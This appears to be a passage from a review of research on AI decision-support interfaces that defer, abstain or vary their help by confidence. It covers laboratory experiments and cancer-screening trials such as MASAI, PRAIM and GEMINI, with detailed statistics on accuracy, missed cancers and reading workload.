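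In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 photographs, without knowing that the AI had deferred on all of them. They saw only a message that the AI had deferred for a quarter of the photographs, only the AI's prediction for another quarter, and both or neither for the rest. The researchers balanced the set so that the AI's predictions were right for exactly half.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
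|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral message | 61.9% | about 59% |

The table shows people's accuracy, with the right-hand column calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. People were most accurate when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Their accuracy was about three points lower when they saw an uncertain prediction with a warning, a design close to what Sargeant and colleagues call selective friction.

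The prediction did more harm than good because photographs that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for people too. Even without seeing the prediction, about 70 percent of people's answers agreed with the AI when it was right, so showing the prediction could correct few answers. When the AI was wrong, 45 percent agreed, so the prediction could mislead many more people. Without a deferral message, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure of their own answer.

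With half the predictions wrong, those two effects add up to a loss of 1.8 points. The AI was actually right on 57.7 percent of deferred photographs, and at that accuracy the loss would be only about 0.7 points. If the effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would start to help once the AI was right more than about 63 percent of the time. The model in the worked example is right on 75 percent of its uncertain cases, so by this estimate its users would do better if they saw the answer. The confidence threshold for expanded review may therefore be too high for deciding when to withhold the answer, and a tool might need a second, lower threshold for that.

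Bondi and colleagues believe the deferral message helped because people took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent. Two specialists who worked with these photographs took the same test, and both did better with the message. Still, the researchers doubt that their results will hold for other tasks, other kinds of AI support or more expert users.

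### When the AI withholds one answer out of several

Jabbour and colleagues tested abstention on 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of the three causes. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, so it could show two scores and replace the third with the message "the model defers to you".

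Each clinician treated three simulated patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that abstained. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm they understood that an abstention was not an opinion about the patient.

The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses, not the model's confidence, to choose which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and some right ones, which made up about 11 percent of the hidden scores. A real system would have to guess which scores were wrong, so it would show some wrong scores and probably hide more right ones. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to an unusually accurate form of abstention.

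The results below cover only the decisions where the AI's score was wrong and the few where it was right but the researchers hid it.

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (patients who needed the treatment and didn't get it) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (patients who got the treatment without needing it) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

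Abstention recovered 5 of the 12 points that clinicians lost when they saw the scores. The remaining gap (55 versus 62 percent) was not statistically significant, so abstention may have recovered more than these figures suggest. Clinicians went back to giving unnecessary treatments about as often as they did without AI. But they still missed more necessary treatments, with a false negative rate of 42 percent compared with 31 percent without AI, a statistically significant increase. The paper argues that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

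It offers two explanations. Clinicians may have read an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the causes for which the AI did show a score may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely. If either explanation were right, clinicians should have given fewer treatments overall, so false positives should also have fallen below 40 percent. They did not, but the estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 19 to 68 percent, so a fall can't be ruled out.

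Tiredness or haste could also account for some of the extra omissions, because every clinician treated the patients without AI first and no group continued without AI for comparison. The form may have contributed too, because it counted any treatment that clinicians left unselected as a decision not to treat. Requiring a "yes" or "no" for each withheld condition might have prompted them to consider it, but the study didn't test this.

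Experience with decision-support tools may limit the rise in false negatives, which was 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians.

People did better with a deferral message in the Serengeti study but made more omissions in this one, perhaps because of how much the AI withheld. Each Serengeti photograph posed a single question, so people could take a message only as a sign that the question was hard. The clinicians saw a blank beside two scores, which made it easier to mistake the blank for a "no". The studies also used different baselines. Bondi and colleagues' participants knew that an AI was involved and saw the photographs without messages in the same session as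 the others, whereas the clinicians' baseline came before they had heard of the AI. The Serengeti results give only overall accuracy, which could hide an increase in missed animals if people raised fewer false alarms.

In the worked example, expanded review catches 85 percent of errors. If abstention reduced that rate in the same proportion as the clinicians' results, which fell from 62 to 55, it would drop to about 75 percent. Uniform review would then be the better choice, because the threshold is about 77 percent.

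### How abstention affects the advice that follows

A confidence-adaptive interface may abstain on one case and give a confident answer on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied whether an abstention affects how people treat a confident answer that follows it. Participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, each with four or five options, two of which were good. They made a choice, read the AI's advice and could then change their answer, but they were never told whether they or the AI had been right.

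One group received advice on all eight decisions. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input to be beneficial. On two of decisions three through six, this group saw only the message "No advice available." The software chose these two decisions at random, so abstention did not depend on confidence. On the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

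| How people rated their own financial skills | Accepted later advice, AI always advised | Accepted later advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent of the sample (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who saw themselves as experts more willing to accept later advice. It seemed to make others less willing, but that decrease was not statistically significant on its own. The difference in effect between the two groups was significant. The effect varied with how skilled people thought they were, but not clearly with how accurate their first answers were.

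Abstention seems to have kept self-perceived experts from losing interest in the AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent over the session among those who always received advice, but rose from 61 to 67 percent among those who experienced abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing every recommendation against their own judgement, and that occasional abstention relieves the burden. Self-perceived experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), but the researchers estimate that this relief accounted for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

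Another possibility is that constant advice annoyed people because it was sometimes pointless. On two decisions, the AI could tell people in the always-advised group to swap one good option for another. But people the AI had disagreed with more often were no less likely to accept advice later.

This gives some support to the hope that people will keep paying attention to an AI that gives advice less often. But the later advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could not hurt. On a short path, some confident answers are wrong, and people who accept them more readily would let more errors through. People who see themselves as experts may need encouragement to accept advice, since they accepted well under half of the good advice when the AI always gave it. Less confident users already accepted most of it and had more to lose when the AI abstained.

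### Estimating whether the person will be right

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built tools that compare the AI's chance of being right on each case with the person's, as learning to defer does, but the person still makes every decision.

Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, so it could serve directly as the AI's chance of being right. The researchers couldn't use people's own confidence in the same way, because an earlier check had found no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy. They estimated each person's chance of being right in four steps:

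1. The person judges 20 cases without AI.
2. The software fits a decision tree to those answers and turns it into if-then rules, such as "more than a certain number of years of education means a high income".
3. The person edits any rules that don't match how they think they decide.
4. For a new case, the software finds the ten most similar cases whose true answers are known, applies the person's rules to them and checks how often the rules are right.

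Closer matches count for more. The estimate is the average, over the ten cases, of

w × r + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

Here r is 1 if the person's rules give the right answer on the similar case and 0 if they don't. A very distant case has a w close to zero and contributes about 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Suppose all ten cases are at a distance of 0.5, so that w is 0.8, and the rules are right on eight of them. Each right answer contributes 0.9 and each wrong one 0.1, so the average is 0.74. If the AI's confidence is lower than that, say 0.70, the tool favours the person.

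In a test with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Their method picked the right one 76 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a rule that chose the AI whenever its confidence was above 0.7.

The main experiment compared three ways of using the estimates. The first displayed both as gauges next to the AI's answer. The second required people to answer before seeing the AI's answer if the tool favoured them, but showed the AI's answer at once if it favoured the AI. The third always showed an explanation but hid the AI's recommendation when the tool favoured the person. The analysis included 289 participants, who each judged 20 further cases on which the AI alone was 70 percent accurate.

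| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| Order of steps depends on the estimates | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden when the tool favours the person | 75.4% |

People using any of the three versions outscored both the AI and people without help. But only the version that changed the order of the steps produced a statistically significant gain over showing just the AI's answer and confidence. One person who used that version said that when the AI went first, "I more or less yielded to the AI's judgment."

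When the AI's confidence was low but its answer was right, people who used the version that could hide the recommendation were less accurate than those who always saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some of those right answers were hidden from them, and Ma and colleagues suspect that they also got used to working without the AI. Asking people to answer first avoids part of this loss of accuracy because they still see the recommendation.

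When the AI was confident but wrong, the case sceptics worry about, people did better with the gauges or the changed order than when they saw only the AI's confidence. If a person is good at a certain kind of case, a tool that tracks this can make them think first even when the AI is confident. But only two of the 20 cases were confident errors, and every participant saw the same two, so the finding may not hold for other confident errors.

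The experiment also had no version that changed the order of the steps based on AI confidence alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from estimating the person's ability and how much came from making people answer first on some cases.

About a quarter of those who saw the gauges said they ignored them, and a similar number doubted that software could judge their ability. Users rated two of the three versions (the gauges and the changed order) as more complex than the display of AI confidence. The method also requires 20 unaided decisions and some rule-editing before it can start. A workplace with records of past decisions and their outcomes could skip some of that, but it would have to update its estimates of people's ability as they learned.

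### Learning which kind of help to give

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning to decide when to show the AI's answer. Reinforcement learning finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by estimating which actions lead to the highest reward. The offline version learns from a fixed record of past decisions, so it doesn't have to experiment on the people who use the finished tool.

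Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with a particular goal or medical condition. On each question, the tool could take one of four actions:

- Give no help.
- Show an explanation without a recommendation.
- Show a recommendation with an explanation.
- Offer both behind a button, for people who wanted them.

The algorithm chose among these based on five inputs. Three described the person: how well they had done at the start, how well they had done so far on similar questions, and their need for cognition, the trait of liking effortful thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found in 2021 that people high in this trait gained more from cognitive forcing. The fourth was the topic of the question, such as safety or the person's goal. The fifth stood for the AI's uncertainty but recorded whether the AI was right. The algorithm therefore used information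 that no real confidence score could fully provide, as did the abstentions in the respiratory-failure study.

The reward combined two goals:

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

Setting λ to 0 trains a policy for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains one for learning. To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people largely random kinds of help and recorded their answers. The algorithm, called Q-learning, then built a table with a value for every combination of inputs and action, and updated each value with the rule

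Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, s is the current combination of inputs, a is the kind of help, r is the reward, and α sets the size of each correction. The term with γ adds the value of the best action on the next question, so the policy can account for later rewards. To optimize for immediate accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, which removes this term. Each value then moves toward the average accuracy of people who received that help in that situation, and the policy picks the help with the highest value.

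The 64 possible situations and four actions make 256 values to estimate from about 3,400 decisions, or roughly 13 decisions per value. Many of the individual choices in the table must therefore be uncertain, although the policy as a whole could still perform well.

The policy trained for accuracy mostly showed a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and gave no help when it was wrong, as one would expect of an algorithm that can distinguish the two cases. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 316 new people. Those who used the policy were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. Policy users high in need for cognition were 75 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for the AI alone. A second experiment with 964 people confirmed the policy's advantage over fixed help and over help chosen at random.

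These results suggest how much a well-informed policy could achieve, but a working tool would do worse because it would sometimes show a wrong recommendation that the AI was confident in. The experiments can't show how quickly the benefit would shrink as such mistakes became more common.

People low in need for cognition rarely clicked the button to see the AI's advice, so they usually went without it. People over-relied on the AI more when they saw only its explanation than when they also saw its recommendation. The explanations may have revealed the recommendation, since an explanation that pilates is good for flexibility pointed to whichever set included pilates.

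Teaching people proved harder than helping them answer. The policy trained for learning never clearly improved people's unaided answers to later questions more than constant recommendations did. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from this policy than from the one trained for accuracy, but the larger second experiment did not replicate this difference.

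## Trials in cancer screening

In the laboratory experiments, the AI was often wrong and most participants were non-specialists with little at stake. In cancer screening, specialists read the images, a missed tumour can kill, and at most about one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer at any one visit. Screening programmes also learn of many missed cancers when the women return with symptoms, so researchers can count some errors that would not appear in a tool's own records.

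### Showing the reader part of a slide

Cervical screening used a version of the short path long before today's AI. Normally, a reader searches an entire slide of cells under a microscope. Two machines, both approved in the US, scan the slide first and take the reader to the places most likely to contain abnormal cells. The BD FocalPoint shows 10 fields of view and the ThinPrep Imaging System shows 22. The reader examines the whole slide only if something in those fields looks abnormal. Every slide that goes to a reader therefore starts on a short path, and the reader's suspicion triggers expanded review, not the machine's uncertainty.

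The FocalPoint also ranks slides by risk. It labels up to a quarter of them "no further review", and a laboratory could file these as negative without anyone looking at them.

In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested both machines in a Manchester laboratory on samples from 72,837 women. Staff read 48,271 of the slides both by hand and with a machine, and the more serious result determined the woman's care. Staff reading by hand did not know which slides would also go through a machine. The main outcome was how many lesions each method detected that were serious enough to treat.

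Machine-assisted reading detected 8 percent fewer lesions than hand reading. Of 687 women with lesions, 83 were detected only by hand reading and 31 only by machine-assisted reading. A first reading took about 1.3 to 1.6 minutes with a machine and 5.3 minutes by hand. The researchers estimated that a reader could read 60 to 80 percent more slides in a day with a machine, but they still advised against adopting the machines.

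Reviewers checked 61 cases that only hand reading had caught and found that the machines had selected the wrong fields in 15. In the other 46, the abnormal cells were in the displayed fields, but the reader had overlooked or misjudged them. When the reviewers looked more closely at 39 such slides, they blamed sparse cells in nine and cells near the edge of the field in seven, and could find no reason in another nine. They also thought that readers found it harder to interpret cells without seeing the rest of the slide. Expanded review was available for all these women, but only if a reader noticed something in the displayed fields.

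Boredom may have contributed. Four of the five staff who used the machines found it easier to concentrate when reading by hand, and several called machine-assisted reading monotonous. Inexperience is a less likely cause, because the two methods disagreed at a steady rate over the three years of the study.

The "no further review" label did much better. The FocalPoint gave it to 22 percent of slides, which included only 3.1 percent of the serious lesions, and under 1 percent when the researchers counted only routine samples. Staff gave these slides a rapid manual check of about 90 seconds. Ten of the women had a serious lesion, and the check, or a repeat scan by the machine, changed the result for only one of them. Quick human confirmation on this short path therefore added very little. Ten cases is a small sample, but direct measurements of this effect are rare.

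Kitchener and colleagues also estimated that reading these slides by hand, rather than skipping them, would be worthwhile only if the health service would pay at least £2,500 for each extra serious lesion found. The threshold formula likewise compares the cost of review with the harm it prevents.

Kitchener and colleagues describe a more favourable Scottish evaluation of the ThinPrep machine. It randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to be read with the machine or by hand, and found high-grade abnormalities at similar rates, 1.45 percent with the machine and 1.38 percent by hand. But it compared readers' reports rather than diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples, and no slide was read both ways.

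### MASAI: one reader or two

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could select which scans need a second reader. It randomised 105,934 women, after their scans were taken, to AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

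The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The number of readers therefore depended on predicted risk, not on the AI's confidence.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
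| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. If the AI had only removed second readers, detection should have stayed the same or fallen, so something else in the design must have helped.

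For scans that scored 8 or more, the AI marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only after reading the scan themselves, much like the second group in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. But they could see the overall risk score from the start, both in the worklist and beside the image. They were also told to recall every woman whose scan was in the top 1 percent for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

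The trial therefore tested routing and assistance together and can't separate their effects. The AI marks might account for the entire gain in detection, and that gain might hide a few extra misses caused by single reading. Separating the effects would require at least two more groups, one with marks but two readers for every scan, and one with routing but no marks.

MASAI is closer to a confidence-adaptive interface than its use of risk scores suggests, because cancer is so rare. About 5,300 women in the AI group would have scored 10. Even if they included every cancer found in the AI group over the next two years, only about 8 percent of them would have had cancer. The AI can therefore realistically rate most scans only as "almost certainly healthy" or "probably healthy". This makes the highest-risk tenth also the tenth about which the AI is least certain, except possibly for the few scans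 at the very top.

### Interval cancers and the "12 percent" claim

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports MASAI's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. Their rate is a better measure of missed cancers than the number found at screening, because a programme can find more cancers without missing fewer.

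The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18 percent more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, here 20 percent. The worst plausible result was an 18 percent increase in interval cancers, so the trial narrowly met its goal. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

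Public accounts blur this distinction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which is accurate as a count (82 against 93) but does not mention that the difference could be due to chance. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* went further by attributing the reduction to the AI. Lund University also reported 27 percent fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), a comparison that Gommers and colleagues present only as descriptive.

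The trial found a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups. The rise needs careful interpretation because researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round.

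Some of the additional cancers were probably dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early, and others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and they found no increase in the mildest kind of non-invasive cancer. These findings favour early detection as the explanation for the increase. Later screening rounds would test this better, since cancers caught early in one round should be missing from the next.

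The most useful figure for designing a short path would be the number of interval cancers among women whose scans had only one reader, because the overall rate can stay level while misses rise among low-scoring scans and fall among high-scoring ones.

### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and an alert

The software used in the German PRAIM study is the closest match in large-scale use to a two-sided confidence-adaptive interface. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites and the 119 radiologists who read their scans. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

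The software scored every scan for suspicion and treated it in one of three ways:

- It tagged the least suspicious scans, nearly 60 percent of them, as "normal" in the worklist.
- It set an alert on the most suspicious 1.5 percent. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If they judged it clear, the software displayed a warning, outlined the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider.
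- It gave no opinion on the rest.

The shortcut for confident negatives is limited, because radiologists still open every tagged scan and enter their own result. The alert is a cognitive forcing function in reverse, since it interrupts radiologists only after they have decided, and only if they disagree with a confident AI. When the AI is uncertain, it abstains, and radiologists read the scan as they always had. PRAIM therefore did not test anything like expanded review for uncertain cases.

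Two radiologists read every scan in both groups. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the software, and for 59 percent of the scans in that group only one did. So most women whose scans had a "normal" tag visible to one radiologist also had a second reader who couldn't see it. Many interfaces that shorten review for confident cases lack this protection.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 percent (plausible range 5.7 to 30.8 percent). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 in the control group. Ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive form that may never become dangerous, accounted for about 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

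#### What the alerts did

| Stage, AI group | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged the scan clear, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed their assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Alerts appeared on fewer than 1 percent of scans, and radiologists followed 48 percent of them. About 38 percent of the women they recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent of all women recalled in the AI group.

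The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alert could account for most of the extra detection in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same scans. It is unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because most of the women involved had no further tests. The researchers plan to look for cancers among these women in later years.

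The alert catches cases where the person is wrong and the AI is confidently right. Sceptics worry about the risk carried by the "normal" tag, which could mislead a person who would have been right when the AI is confidently wrong.

#### Cancers among scans tagged normal

The software also scored the control group's scans, so a rough comparison is possible. The percentages and rates below are calculated from the study's counts, without the adjustments the researchers made to their main results.

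| Scans the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these scans at little more than half the control group's rate. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Automation bias could produce this gap, but the evidence for it is weak. The numbers are small enough that the gap could plausibly be due to chance. Some control-group radiologists may also have switched to other software because a scan tagged normal looked suspicious to them, which would have moved cancers into the control group.

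If the shortfall is real, tagging the AI's confident negatives led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while alerts that questioned the radiologists' own confident negatives led them to find 204. The true number missed could be higher, because the table leaves out cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed.

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the same bias may be beneficial if a "normal" tag makes radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The unadjusted figures don't support this, since the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the scans rated normal.

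The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15 percent lower. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women from the tagged scans to find the 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven across the whole AI group. This is a strong argument for skipping these scans, but more careful reading might have found more than 20 cancers, which would weaken it.

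### How radiologists chose their own comparison group

Radiologists in PRAIM decided scan by scan whether to use the AI software, so the study was not randomised, and they could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they decided. Some of them read all the tagged scans in the AI software, which had a tab for working through them quickly, and then switched to their usual program for the rest. Switching was practical because, for much of the study, the AI software could not zoom in on all four images at once, and because discussing a suspicious scan at a conference was easier when everyone had made their notes in the same program.

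As a result, scans not tagged normal, which contain nearly all the cancers, made up 40.6 percent of the AI group and 46.7 percent of the control group. If reading had been equally accurate in both groups, the AI group would have had about 13 percent fewer cancers detected per woman. Its raw detection rate was instead higher, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 6.0 in the control group, so adjusting for the imbalance makes the AI's advantage larger.

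To correct for it, the researchers estimated the probability that each scan would be read with the AI, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI rated it normal. They gave the most weight to scans for which this probability was close to 50%, because a radiologist who used the software about half the time provides a fairer test of the difference it makes than one who used it for everything. They chose this method after testing several on simulated data, and had to change their original analysis plan to use it.

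Before the correction, the AI group recalled more women than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). After it, the AI group recalled slightly fewer, so the conclusion about recalls depends heavily on whether the correction is right.

The main weakness is that the adjustment divided scans only into "normal" and "not normal". If radiologists moved the most worrying "not normal" scans to their usual program, the control group would still have had harder cases and more cancers, making the AI look less effective than it was. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if radiologists used the AI when they had more time. A check that should have shown no effect gave a result near zero, at 0.8 percent, but its plausible range of −9.9 to 11.6 percent was too wide to rule out a sizeable bias.

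The selection problem also matters to designers of confidence-adaptive interfaces because it shows how radiologists used the software. Its developers intended it for all scans, but some radiologists used it to get through easy cases quickly and read difficult ones outside it, without the alert that would have helped most with those cases.

### GEMINI: what moving the threshold does

In PRAIM, the "normal" tag and the alert each had one target rate. GEMINI, reported by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, compared several thresholds in the same group of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. It combined a live test with simulations, and the two provide different kinds of evidence.

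In the live part, two radiologists read each scan without AI, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall the woman but the AI would have, two or three senior radiologists reviewed the scan again with the suspicious areas outlined. The AI sent 1,345 scans to this extra review. The senior radiologists recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found another 106 cancers. A third reader had already cleared four of the 11 women.

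This alert and the one in PRAIM serve similar purposes but use very different thresholds. GEMINI's extra review covered 12.4 percent of scans and found one cancer for every 122 scans reviewed. PRAIM's alert appeared on 0.9 percent of scans and led to one cancer being found for every 11 alerts. Part of the gap exists because two readers had already cleared GEMINI's scans before the extra review, but the threshold probably explains much of it.

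The researchers simulated the other workflows rather than trying them on live cases. They recorded the AI's answers in the background and calculated what would have happened if it had replaced the second radiologist, either whenever it agreed with the first or only when both would have cleared the woman. These tools would adapt to agreement between the radiologist and the AI, a rough substitute for confidence. The study used four of the software's preset thresholds, from 1 (the fewest flags) to 4 (the most).

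| Workflow | Evidence | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review, threshold 2 | Live | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| Extra review, threshold 1 | Simulated | +4% | +9.3% | 10 more |
| AI replaces second reader on any agreement, threshold 1 | Simulated | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer |
| AI replaces second reader on agreed negatives, threshold 3 | Simulated | −37% | −12.2% | No change |
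| Agreed negatives at threshold 3, plus extra review at threshold 2 | Part live, part simulated | Up to −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |

All comparisons are with ordinary double reading. The first two rows show the effect of sending more scans for extra review. At threshold 1, the AI would have flagged 896 scans and the seniors would have found 10 cancers. Threshold 2 would have added 449 reviews and 10 recalls to find one more cancer. A team choosing a threshold needs to know this marginal yield, because the average yield at threshold 2, one cancer per 122 reviews, is much higher.

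The last row shows the workflow that the researchers chose in advance as their main one. Its saving is 31 percent if one radiologist does each extra review, and 19 percent if three do. Across the ten workflows that combined replacement with extra review, recalls ranged from 5.6 percent lower than with double reading to 12 percent higher. Whether AI reduces recalls may therefore depend as much on how it is set up as on which product is used.

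The simulations assume that the first radiologist would make the same decisions in a workflow where a second radiologist might not look at the scan. Radiologists may read more carefully when they know they have no backup. They might also agree with the AI more often if they learned that agreement closes the case. de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess such changes. The study also tested 17 workflows on the same 117 cancers, so the workflow that performed best would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere. The researchers don't yet have the follow-up data to count interval cancers.

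The AI's recall rate rose even with a fixed threshold. The hospital had set the threshold using its own older scans, on which the AI recommended recall in 13.0 percent of cases. During the study, the figure was 14.6 percent, which amounts to about 170 extra flags in a study of this size. The rise may have happened because the mammography machines had received a software update. The vendor had recommended recalibrating first, but the team had neither the time nor the approvals.

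The AI software could not process about 10 percent of the examinations it received, because they fell outside its intended use, and a computer fault kept another 4,992 women's scans from reaching it. A working programme needs a default path for such cases, and the savings in the table don't apply to them.

### Readings saved and minutes saved

MASAI's 44 percent and GEMINI's 31 percent are reductions in the number of readings. The reduction in reading time is probably smaller, because the readings that a risk score removes are mostly of unremarkable scans, which radiologists read quickly.

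In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those with an alert. The averages were higher, at 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for all other scans. The AI tagged 56.7 percent of scans normal, and Eisemann and colleagues count skipping these as a 56.7 percent cut in workload. At the average times, though, they took up only about 43 percent of the reading time.

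Counting readings can also understate the work saved. GEMINI counted each extra review as at least one full reading, but 63 percent of these reviews took 30 seconds or less. In more than half of the dismissals, the radiologists had compared the scan with the woman's earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. The AI did not use earlier scans, so a version that did might have spared them much of this work.

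Stopwatch figures can also overstate how much faster a method is in practice. In the cervical trial, observers timed machine-assisted reading at three to four times the speed of manual reading. When staff logged whole days of work, it was only about twice as fast, at roughly 20 slides an hour compared with nine. Whole days include breaks, paperwork and interruptions, which take the same time with either method.

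None of these figures shows that radiologists spent the time they saved on harder cases, as supporters of the pattern expect. PRAIM could measure time only in the AI software, so it can't show whether people spent longer on the untagged scans than they would have without AI. Nor can it show how much the tag sped up reading, because the tagged scans were easier to begin with. In the cervical trial, the FocalPoint's ranking seems to have made no difference to effort. Staff spent 3.4 minutes on slides in the highest-risk fifth and 3.2 minutes on those in the lowest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

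### Reading almost nothing but normal scans

Routing changes the mix of cases a reader sees. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found one cancer in every 155 scans overall, but only one in every 7,700 scans tagged normal. Most of MASAI's radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year. A radiologist who read 5,000 a year, all of them tagged normal as in PRAIM, would find a cancer about once every 18 months.

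Abnormal slides are rare in cervical cancer screening, which makes it hard for readers to stay alert. *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women, links missed cases in manual slide reading to this low prevalence. It also reports that readers confirmed more than 99 percent of the results that an AI had called normal, and suggests that most such slides could therefore be excluded from manual reading. But with so few abnormal slides, readers who had stopped looking carefully would also confirm more than 99 percent, so the agreement is very weak evidence that either the AI or the readers were accurate.

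High-risk scans have the opposite problem. Radiologists who see that a scan scored 10 in MASAI know that it is several times more likely than average to show cancer. They may look harder, or they may see tumours in harmless shadows. It is reassuring that false alarms did not rise overall in MASAI, but a decrease among low-scoring scans could have offset an increase among high-scoring ones.

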